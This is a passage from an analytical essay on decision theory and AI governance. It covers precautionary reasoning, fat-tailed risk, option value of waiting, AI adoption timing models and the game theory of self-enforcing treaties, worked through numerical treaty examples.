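A risk-avoidant state can accept a less reliable treaty than a risk-neutral state can. With Buchak's weighting r(x) = x² and a 5% chance of disaster without the treaty, a risk-avoidant state should join if the treaty's own chance of disaster is below about 3.2%. For a risk-neutral state, the threshold is 1.4%. Extra weight on the worst outcome therefore helps the case for a treaty only if the treaty makes that outcome less likely. A state may be unable to put a number on the danger of joining or of staying out, but it needs some idea of how the two compare.

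### Realistic dangers and consistent precautions

Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic rules out Manson's vengeful God, but it doesn't help when the precaution has realistic dangers of its own. Steel argues that any fixed standard of evidence has this problem. If the harm from the precaution also meets the standard, the principle recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. On Steel's reading, Gardiner's principle also applies only when the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, so it doesn't apply to a treaty that could fail.

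Turner and Hartzell observe, however, that raising the standard of evidence makes the precautionary principle cover fewer of the cases people wanted it for, those where the science is uncertain. But if the principle requires very little evidence, people may know too little about the causes of the danger to tell which precaution would work. For example, negotiators who don't know what makes an AI model dangerous will struggle to decide what a treaty should limit. Turner and Hartzell suspect that the principle is plausible only while it stays vague, and that it is more useful for uniting people around shared concerns than for making decisions.

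Some defenders reply that a precaution should be judged only against the danger it addresses. In the philosopher Per Sandin's example, prescribing antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection even though heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel reasonably rejects this reply because nothing justifies leaving a plausible and serious harm out of the decision. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good. But a government that imposes a regulation is also acting, so the duty not to cause harm would cover any harm the regulation causes.

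A better reply is that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel reviewed past decisions and found that long delays often led to serious and lasting harm. In many supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments had not regulated at all. Where they had, the regulations were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This is good evidence against assuming that precautions usually do as much harm as they prevent. It is weaker evidence about a treaty restricting a whole technology, which is a much bigger step than a label.

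Steel's own solution is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly consistent precaution. To apply proportionality, a government first sets a safety target and treats failure to meet it as the harm. It then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

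Suppose a government aims to avoid any event that kills millions. If its standard of evidence is mere possibility, both uncontrollable AI and a war over the treaty meet it, so that version of the precautionary principle cannot justify the treaty. If the standard is "some scientific evidence" and only the danger from AI meets it, the government can consistently recommend the treaty, though a cheaper measure that achieves the same aim might still be preferable on grounds of efficiency. If both dangers meet every standard equally well, the government has to look for a treaty less likely to cause a war. Steel applies the same test to pre-emptive war. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend invading Iraq in 2003, precaution could not justify the invasion.

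Steel's answer works well when the evidence for one danger is stronger than the evidence for the other. It shows that precaution need not be self-defeating, but it is less useful to a government that cannot tell which danger has stronger evidence.

### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson raised a different objection. He argued that some formal versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other requirements of rational choice, even if they never contradict themselves. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the proof in words. The chooser can compare how likely outcomes are but has no numerical probabilities. Some outcomes, such as a thousand deaths a year from a pesticide, count as fatal, and the others do not. Peterson's more powerful theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

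- Precaution: if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, the chooser prefers the option whose fatal outcome is less likely, provided the difference is large enough.
- Trade-offs, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition: a better chance of a good outcome can exactly make up for some non-negligible increase in the chance of a fatal one.
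- Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another in every scenario, the chooser does not prefer the other.
- Total order: the chooser can rank all the options, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.

Peterson proved that no chooser can satisfy all four. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018), which proves a stronger version of the theorem, explains that the conflict arises because small increases in danger can add up to a large one. The proof needs no numbers, but they make it easier to follow. Suppose the precaution axiom applies when the chances of catastrophe differ by at least three percentage points, and policies A, B, C and D carry a 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% chance of catastrophe. Each policy after A brings enough extra prosperity to make up for being one point more dangerous than the policy before it. B is then at least as good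 as A, C as B, and D as C, so D must be at least as good as A. But catastrophe is three points more likely under D than under A, so the precaution axiom requires the chooser to prefer A.

Peterson concluded that the principle should not be used to select policies, a view he repeated in the title of Peterson (2007), *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*. Defenders usually reject the trade-off axiom instead. Boyer-Kassem argues that the principle treats fatal outcomes as different in kind, so that ordinary benefits can't compensate for them, and so it conflicts with an axiom that says they can. Steel objects to the word "exactly". If people can describe the evidence only as "some" or "strong", nobody can say what increase in danger would exactly offset an improvement from a good outcome to an excellent one.

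Stefánsson avoids Steel's objection by assuming only that a large enough benefit can at least make up for some increase in danger. The contradiction remains, so a defender of precaution has to reject even this weaker axiom. Stefánsson uses AI research to show what rejecting it would involve. The research plausibly makes catastrophe more likely, but most people who know this still support it because it promises benefits such as fewer road deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Someone who rejects all trade-offs would have to oppose the research whenever the added danger was big enough to count, no matter how large the benefits. Many defenders of precaution don't want to go that far, and some complain that critics unfairly attribute this position to them.

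Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that rejecting dominance or total order does not avoid the contradiction either. His version uses neither axiom and allows for outcomes and likelihoods that cannot be compared. It needs only the precaution axiom and a single exception to it, where the option with the considerably likelier catastrophe is still acceptable. The two contradict each other almost by definition, so the theorem is less surprising than Peterson's, but it makes clear that the precaution axiom allows no exceptions.

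Boyer-Kassem also denies that Peterson's precaution axiom captures what people mean by precaution. He imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant, either of which could kill the repair team. To put numbers on his example, suppose the first method could kill the team in one way, with a 10% chance, and the second in five ways, each with a 4% chance. The axiom compares only the most likely fatal scenario for each method, so it favours the second, although the team is twice as likely to die using it. Stefánsson replies that the five scenarios have the same result and should count as one. He accepts that the axiom can go wrong when an option has several different fatal outcomes, and limits his own argument to cases with only one.

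Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and applying precaution second. The chooser discards any option that doesn't have the highest expected value on at least one probability in the plausible range, then applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to the rest. Suppose the danger without the treaty is again between 1% and 10%, but the treaty now carries its own 1% chance of disaster, so joining is worth about 49. Each option is better somewhere in the range, so both survive the first step, and the state joins at the second. The philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. Stewart's order seems safer when the precaution can also cause a catastrophe, because it rules out any precaution that is worse than an alternative on every plausible estimate.

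### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Expected value is also hard to use for catastrophes. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, which shows that under certain assumptions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no limit. The theorem depends on fat tails, meaning that the probability of an outcome shrinks only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme.

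Suppose each step up in severity makes a loss ten times as large. If each step is also a hundredth as likely as the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If each step is instead a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. The worst outcomes then dominate the calculation even though they are extremely unlikely.

Weitzman's model has a present and an uncertain future. If C is future consumption, the value today of one guaranteed extra unit of it is

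β × E[C^(−η)]

where E means the expected value, β discounts the future and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman also assumes that the growth of consumption follows a bell curve whose width nobody knows. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and their uncertainty about it gives the resulting distribution a fat tail. The value of an extra unit then rises faster than the probability of needing it falls, so the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, society should give up almost everything it has today to secure a little more for the future.

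Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. If an analyst sets a floor below which consumption can't fall, the answer becomes finite, but it then depends heavily on where the floor is. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the extreme tail can be badly misleading.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption rises without limit as people approach destitution. The second condition implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid a minute chance of losing all consumption, yet people accept small chances of death for modest benefits every day. Nordhaus warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety". He did agree that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal.

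Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the tail is still hard to estimate. The theorem also supports precaution less than it seems to. If a treaty could cause a war whose possible losses also had a fat tail, the expected loss would be infinite with or without the treaty. Neither expected value nor maximin could then distinguish between the options.

### Tiny probabilities and cut-offs

Even without infinities, a tiny chance of something enormous can determine a decision. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later retold it as a dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that this is true. The stranger then promises more than a quadrillion times the value of the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected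 value without limit, he has to hand over the wallet.

The treaty example has the same weakness if the catastrophe is a million times worse, at −1 billion. A one-in-25-million chance of catastrophe would then be enough to justify a treaty that always worked. But the treaty's own failures would be a million times worse too. If the chance of catastrophe without the treaty were one in a million, the treaty would have to reduce it by at least 4% to be worth joining. Nobody could tell whether a treaty had reduced so small a chance by 4% or increased it.

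Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, contrasts philosophers, who can invent gods with strange motives, with safety engineers at nuclear plants, who don't have that freedom. Regulators commonly ignore dangers below a certain probability, such as one in a million, a practice that lawyers and risk analysts call the *de minimis* principle. It lets Pascal refuse to hand the mugger his wallet, and it stops people from blocking a project with a far-fetched story. It doesn't help a state choose between a 5% danger and a 1.4% one, because both are far above any sensible cut-off.

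A cut-off also fails when small dangers accumulate. Stefánsson shows that a regulator could approve every chemical in a set one at a time and still have to reject the set as a whole, even if the chemicals don't interact. Suppose the cut-off is one in 10,000, and each of a thousand chemicals has an independent one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Every chemical passes, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is nearly 5%. To be safe, the regulator would have to assess all the chemicals that anyone might ever want to use together, as one set, which Stefánsson says is not feasible.

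A regulator that approved AI models one by one would face the same problem, and a developer could get a large danger past the cut-off by dividing a project into small parts. The regulator could instead limit the total danger and give each activity a share of it. Small dangers would then count toward the limit, but the regulator would need a rough estimate of each danger and of how many more activities would follow.

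## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting to learn

So far, the state in the treaty example has made one final decision using only what it knew at the time. Real governments can often decide again. If researchers may soon find out whether AI can be controlled, a choice the state can revise has an advantage over one it can't, and economists have a way to measure that advantage.

### A bonus for the choice that can be undone

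The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development can't be undone and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land. A planner who preserves it can still choose to develop it later, when more is known. Preservation is therefore worth more than a comparison of expected values suggests, if the comparison assumes that nobody will learn anything. This holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result in the same year.

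The extra value is called quasi-option value. In a discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

*Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution* (Treich, 2000) gives a numerical example. A project such as a dam costs 500 to build and brings in 200 immediately. In the next period it brings in either 1,000 or nothing, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth −500 + 200 + 500/1.1, or about 154.5, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead. If the planner can instead wait one period, learn the outcome, and build only if the project will bring in 1,000, the planner loses the first 200 but has an even chance of a net gain of 500, which is worth 250/1.1, or about 227.3. Waiting is therefore better, even though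 building now passes the cost-benefit test.

The general reason is simple. Let v be the value of going ahead later, which depends on facts the planner doesn't know yet, and let the value of not going ahead be zero. For a planner who has kept the choice open,

value of learning = E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0)

The first term is the planner's expected payoff from learning v before choosing, and the second is the payoff from choosing with only the average value of v. The first term can't be smaller than the second, because a planner who learns v is free to ignore it. In Treich's example v is either 500 or −500, so the first term is 250 and the second is zero. A planner who has already built gains nothing from learning v, because it is too late to change the decision.

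Economists use two slightly different measures here, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has kept the choice open, which in Treich's example is the whole 227.3. The option value used in studying business investment is the net advantage of keeping the choice open over committing now, which is 227.3 − 154.5, or about 73. Only the second measure is enough to decide whether to wait, because even a large quasi-option value can be too small to justify waiting if the immediate gains are large enough.

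Both measures depend on uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning. If the planner could recover the 500, it would be best to build at once and withdraw if the news was bad. If the planner would learn nothing new by waiting, the delay would only waste time.

### Irreversibility on both sides

People usually cite this result in favour of precaution, since the extinction of a species, including our own, is permanent. But precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that policy costs, as well as benefits, can be impossible to recover, and mentions fishing fleets as a standard example of equipment that is hard to use for anything else.

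Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, compared the two kinds of irreversibility in climate change. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage turns out to be severe and permanent, but it may also want to build less pollution-control equipment, in case the damage turns out to be mild and the money wasted. These opposing reasons both apply Arrow and Fisher's argument. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, also from 1996, used a computer model of the climate and the economy and found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

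Whether to wait depends on how fast we learn as well as on what can be undone. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses climate policy as a worked example and finds that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

Irreversible losses are possible with or without an AI treaty. Without one, a dangerous system could escape human control and might never be recovered. But if a treaty has no exit clause, it is hard to leave under the Vienna Convention, and the research teams and companies it closed down might take years to rebuild. Any deaths for lack of a drug that AI would have discovered would also be irreversible. Irreversibility therefore can't determine whether to adopt a treaty unless we also know how likely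 and how large each loss is.

The word "wait" is also ambiguous, because a government can wait to join a treaty, which lets AI development continue in the meantime, or wait to use AI, which holds it back. Supporters of either choice can claim that it keeps options open, and Arrow and Fisher's result supports whichever choice actually does so.

### The treaty example with learning

Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI proves uncontrollable. If the state could never learn anything more, joining a permanent treaty would be worth 60 and staying out would be worth 45, so the state would join. Now suppose that researchers will eventually find out for certain whether AI can be controlled. The state has three options.

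It can wait, and join only if the danger turns out to be real. With a 95% chance AI is controllable and the state gets 100. With a 5% chance it isn't. In that case, let h be the chance that the danger strikes before anyone recognises it, which gives −1,000. Otherwise the state joins in time and gets 60. Waiting is worth

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × [60(1 − h) − 1,000h] = 98 − 53h

The state can instead join a revocable treaty now, which the parties will lift if AI proves safe. Suppose the state loses 10 in benefits during the years under the treaty, and so ends up with 90 if AI is controllable. If AI is uncontrollable, the treaty stays and the state gets 60. The revocable treaty is therefore worth 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60, or 88.5. A permanent treaty is still worth 60, because the state can't act on anything it learns. The quasi-option value of the revocable treaty is the difference, 28.5.

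Waiting is better than joining the revocable treaty only if h, the chance of missing the danger until it is too late, is below about 18%. It is better than joining the permanent treaty if h is below about 72%. The case for joining early therefore depends heavily on which treaty is on offer. A state that puts h at 40% should join a revocable treaty at once, but wait rather than join a permanent one.

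These thresholds move a good deal with the chance that AI is uncontrollable in the first place:

| Chance that AI proves uncontrollable | Waiting beats the revocable treaty if h is below | Waiting beats the permanent treaty if h is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 93% | any value |
| 5% | 18% | 72% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 15% |

In every row, waiting is better than the revocable treaty only if the combined chance that AI is uncontrollable and that nobody notices in time is below roughly 0.8 or 0.9%. A state that can't estimate the two chances separately may still have a view on the combined one.

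If the state has no view at all about the probabilities, the rules for deep uncertainty reject waiting but rank the treaties differently. Maximin compares worst outcomes, which are −1,000 for waiting and 60 for each treaty, so it ranks the treaties equally. It does not count the benefit of being able to lift a treaty when the news is good. Minimax regret does count it and favors the revocable treaty, whose largest regret is 10, compared with 40 for the permanent treaty and 1,060 for waiting.

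The example makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the treaty always works and that a late treaty works as well as an early one, although by then a dangerous technology might have spread to countries and companies that no treaty could reach. It also assumes that the state learns the truth equally well under all three options, and that the parties lift the treaty if AI is safe and never lift it by mistake.

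That last assumption makes the revocable treaty look better than it is. If the parties have a chance e of wrongly clearing an uncontrollable AI as safe, the revocable treaty is worth 88.5 − 53e, and the permanent treaty is worth more when e is above about 54%. At least at a 5% risk, then, even a fairly unreliable safety test would make the revocable treaty better than the permanent one. The test would have to be much more reliable to make the revocable treaty better than waiting, if the state that waited would somehow avoid the same mistake.

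A more basic doubt is whether waiting counts as an option in the economists' sense. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every decision made in stages is a real option. The chooser needs a credible right to act later and a limit on what can be lost in the meantime. An investor who puts off building a factory has both, but a state that puts off an AI treaty may have neither, since the catastrophe could come first and the other parties may no longer be willing to negotiate. The revocable treaty limits the loss, but to count as an option it also needs a credible right to lift the restrictions. Treich defines a precautionary measure as a prudent and *temporary* decision to manage a lack of knowledge, so a treaty that nobody could ever lift would not qualify.

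### Does expecting to learn justify more caution now?

Arrow and Fisher's argument shows that flexibility is valuable, but not that a society expecting to learn more should be more careful today than one that doesn't expect to. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when such a society should be more careful.

They imagine a society that consumes a product over two periods. The product may be toxic, and any harm comes in the second period and depends on the total consumed, minus whatever has decayed. Between the periods, researchers learn something about how toxic the product is. They compare two such societies that start with the same beliefs but expect research of different quality, and ask whether the one expecting better research should consume less in the first period.

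The prospect of better research has two opposing effects on how much the society consumes today. Better research lets it make better choices later, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to cut consumption now. But it will also consume a lot if the news is good and little if the news is bad, which makes its future consumption more variable. A careful society prepares for that by consuming less today. Gollier and colleagues call this second effect the precautionary effect.

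Which effect wins depends on the society's utility function v, which gives the value of each level of consumption. Economists measure aversion to risk by A = −v″/v′, which is larger the more a person dislikes a gamble. They measure prudence by P = −v‴/v″, which is larger the more a person saves up against an uncertain future. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better research justifies more caution now only if

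P > 2A

so prudence has to be more than twice risk aversion. This is also enough to justify it in some important cases, for example when the harm can take only two values.

This condition is demanding. In the family of utility functions that economists use most, a single number, γ, measures risk aversion. A is then γ/x at consumption x, and P is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100. If γ is exactly 1, better research does not change what the society should do today. The paper suggests this may be why several early climate models found that learning hardly mattered. If γ is 2, the society should consume *more* of the suspect product while it waits for the results.

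Irreversibility changes this. Gollier and colleagues model it by adding the constraint that society can't remove the toxin faster than it naturally decays. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, moving from no research to the best research they consider cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With the constraint and γ at 1, good enough research now favours cutting back. With γ at 2, the two effects conflict, and better research can raise or lower consumption. The economists Alistair and David Ulph found an even more awkward case, a standard model of global warming in which the prospect of learning could justify higher emissions today. Gollier and colleagues add that they could probably have reversed their own result by making pollution control irreversible instead, as Kolstad did.

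So expecting to know more in ten years is not by itself an argument for or against a treaty. But I would not apply the P > 2A condition directly to AI.

In the toxin model, harm grows in proportion to use, and the society survives to act on what it learns. A sudden, irreversible catastrophe is closer to the case where the irreversibility constraint provides most of the justification for early action. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list a dislike of unknown probabilities as a third possible reason for early action, alongside irreversibility and the precautionary effect. They also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to protect domestic industries from foreign competition.

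### How fast to adopt AI

Economists have since applied the same ideas to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

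Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly good news. In their numerical example the initial chance is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. If nothing has happened after 20 years, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch once

this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck

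The least dangerous sectors pass this test first, so adoption should begin slowly and speed up later. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the sectors using the new one would be stuck with it, and a disaster would do damage worth between one and five times a sector's output. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the new technology if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

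When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capability, so being stuck with a more capable technology is worse. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology does good, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

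Private companies would adopt the new technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or a rule keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the chance of disaster is low enough. The rule is the closest measure in their paper to the revocable treaty, since it restricts the most harmful uses and then lifts the restriction. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and should be treated with caution.

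The most important of those assumptions is that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if people can discover the harms only by using AI.

His model has two periods. Suppose each unit of AI use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal whether AI is harmful, and that the planner could then stop. If the chance of harm is μ, the first period is worth 1 − 4μ on average. The second is worth 1 − μ, because the planner continues only if AI is harmless. The total is positive whenever μ is below 40%.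 A planner who thinks the chance of harm is 35% should therefore adopt AI immediately, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out.

If adoption can't be reversed, learning by use should make an optimist adopt AI more slowly and a moderate pessimist adopt it faster. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI fully, but one who can learn from use should adopt only about two-thirds of it at first. At 28%, the first planner would adopt none, and the second should still adopt about 43%. Under lab learning, an optimist should also slow down, but a pessimist has no reason to speed up.

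The two papers therefore disagree mostly about where knowledge comes from. Gans observes that regulators already test drugs and building materials before people use them widely. Such testing works when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, but less well when the harm depends on how millions of people respond, as with a social media algorithm or AI in schools. He is mainly concerned with harms of this second kind, such as misinformation and lost jobs, which he describes as not unprecedented. His argument is much weaker for extinction, because nobody can learn from it afterwards, but it could still apply to smaller accidents that give warning of a larger one.

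Gans's point also affects the treaty example, which assumed that the state learns as much under the treaty as outside it. Let k be the chance that, if AI is safe, the parties find this out under the treaty and lift it. The revocable treaty is then worth 60 + 28.5k. If k is one half, that is about 74, and waiting is better whenever h is below about 45%, rather than below 18%. A treaty that stopped all research on powerful models could make k so small that the treaty became permanent by accident. One that allowed supervised experiments would keep k higher. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes a similar middle course for companies, which can pay for a limited trial, learn from it, and still decide against full deployment.

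### Waiting for safety research

In the models so far, waiting lets people learn whether a technology is dangerous. Waiting can also make it less dangerous if researchers use the time well. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

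He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He estimates that they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence went well and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everybody, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

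The 97% limit depends mostly on the assumption that success would bring 1,400 years. If it brought 60 years instead, the limit would be 33%. Caution of the kind Buchak defends has a smaller effect. With r(q) = q^2.5, which is close to the most caution she considers reasonable, the limit is still about 76%.

Bostrom then allows the danger to fall with time. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, but some people who would have benefited die before it happens. In a rough version of the calculation, people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% die each year. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% today and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth every year. When the risk reaches 20%, another year of research would cut it by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die in that year, each losing an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two points.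 Further delay stops being worthwhile at that point, after almost nine years.

If research cut the danger by only 1% of its level each year, people should launch at once, because waiting would reduce the danger too little. If it cut the danger by 90% a year, they would need to wait only about two years. In Bostrom's full model, very fast and very slow progress also favour an earlier launch, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. Valuing future years less, at a discount rate of 3%, makes the best delay longer. For many settings he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

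These results bear on a treaty only for someone who shares Bostrom's starting point, which counts only the interests of people now alive. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he set aside which timing would minimise the danger to humanity's survival, and that an overall judgement would have to include it. If future generations count, a 20% chance of extinction puts far more at stake than the lives of people now living, while a few years' delay harms those generations very little. The best delay could then be much longer.

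Bostrom's advice to pause late makes most sense if safety researchers learn much more from advanced systems than from earlier ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a late pause is better, using a model in which the danger at any moment depends on AI capability and safety knowledge, and the planner can add one period of learning, early or late. Learning early reduces the danger over more of the development that follows, but learning late has two possible advantages, since stronger models may make safety research more productive and knowledge gained from weak models may go out of date. If neither holds, learning early is best. Even if both hold, a late pause can be worse, because people face the danger without the extra knowledge until then and live with a more dangerous system during the pause.

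## Why states join treaties and keep them under uncertainty

In the treaty example so far, a state gains the treaty's protection simply by joining. A real treaty protects a state only if enough other states join and keep it, and a state may get much of that protection without joining. So every government may agree that the world needs a treaty and still have a good reason not to join.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

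Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to cut back a dangerous activity. A state that cuts gives up 2.5, and its cut gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and gives up 2.5, for a net gain of 7.5. But a state receives only 1 of the 10 in benefits that its own cut creates. If the other nine cut, it gains 7.5 by cutting and 9 by refusing. If none of them cuts, it loses 1.5 by cutting and nothing by refusing. Refusing is better by 1.5 whatever the others do, so no state cuts and none gains anything.

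Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners. They would both get short sentences if neither confessed, but each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. A state that benefits from other states' cuts without making its own is free-riding.

In a coordination game, a state wants to cut as long as enough others do. Suppose the activity causes a catastrophe if it passes a threshold, and the world stays below that threshold only if all ten states cut. The catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 10. If the other nine cut, a state gets 7.5 by cutting and −1 by refusing, so it cuts. If it expects even one other state to refuse, its own cut can't prevent the catastrophe, and it does better by 1.5 if it refuses too. Everyone cutting and nobody cutting are therefore both stable outcomes. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*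 gives the example of a limit on global warming that the world can keep only if large emitters such as China and the United States cut their emissions. A large emitter that is confident that the others will cut then has a selfish reason to cut as well.

A treaty is much more useful in a coordination game than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, states need only be sure that the others will make cuts, and negotiating, signing and ratifying a treaty in public can give them that assurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state is tempted not to make cuts even when it is certain the others will.

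Worst-case reasoning can make coordination harder. If a government applies maximin to what the other states might do, the worst outcome of cutting is that nobody else cuts and the catastrophe happens anyway, which is worth −11.5. The worst outcome of refusing is worth −10, so the government refuses, even though all ten states would be far better off if they all cut. Minimax regret favours cutting, because the largest regret from cutting is 1.5 and the largest from refusing is 8.5. Maximin favours the treaty only if the government assumes the other states will comply, which is a strong assumption when no state has joined yet.

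### Agreements that enforce themselves

No world government can enforce a treaty, so *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines which agreements states would keep without one. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

The ten-state example follows a simple model of this kind in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003). States first decide whether to join. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. The model has no catastrophe threshold, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

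The treaty is stable only with three members. With two, each cut would bring the pair a total of 2 and cost 2.5, so neither state cuts. With three, each cut brings the group 3 at the same cost, so they all cut and each gains 0.5. If one left, the other two would stop cutting and its gain would fall from 0.5 to zero, so it stays. A fourth state gets 3 as an outsider but would get only 1.5 as a member, so it doesn't join.

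The three members gain 0.5 each and the seven outsiders gain 3 each. Their total of 22.5 is poor compared with the 75 they would gain if all ten states cut.

In general, the stable number of members is the smallest number whose combined benefit from one cut covers the cost of that cut. More expensive cuts therefore produce larger treaties, but also leave less to gain from cooperating:

| Cost of cutting | Members of the stable treaty | Gain to each state if all ten cut | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
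| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 30% |
| 5.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

All ten states join only in the last row, where they gain little from cooperating. Kolstad describes this pattern as well known and depressing. It also shows that a treaty with many members may achieve little. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, by Finus and Pintassilgo, uses a model in which states choose how much to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. If the states are identical, the stable treaty again has three members, however many states there are.

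These results depend on what a state expects to happen after it leaves. Kolstad reviews a proposal by the economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens in which the agreement lapses if any state leaves. All ten states would then stay, since each would lose its 7.5 by leaving. But the threat is hard to believe, because the nine remaining members would get 6.5 each if they kept the agreement going and nothing if they let it lapse.

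A more believable idea is that governments consider how others would respond if they left. Suppose a treaty has six members, each gaining 3.5. A short-sighted member would leave, expecting to get 5 as an outsider. A far-sighted one would stay, because it would foresee others leaving too, until only three members remained and its own gain fell to 3. A treaty with nine members can also last, because one departure would lead to others until six remained. This makes larger treaties possible, but only if every government predicts the same chain of departures and believes the others do too.

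States also deal with one another repeatedly, so they could punish a cheat by suspending their own cuts for a while. Barrett's 1994 article models this, treating a threatened punishment as credible only if the other parties would not prefer to call it off and resume cooperating. This rules out many tough-sounding threats, because those who suspend their cuts lose the benefits too. In both of his models, when many states share the problem, agreements achieve little more than states would acting alone.

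### Penalties for staying out

Treaty members can change these incentives by making it costly to stay outside. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 0.3 on every outsider, for instance by restricting trade. With n members, an outsider gets the benefit of n cuts minus the penalties, or n − 0.3n. If it joins, it gets n + 1 − 2.5, or n − 1.5. Joining is better when

0.3n > 1.5

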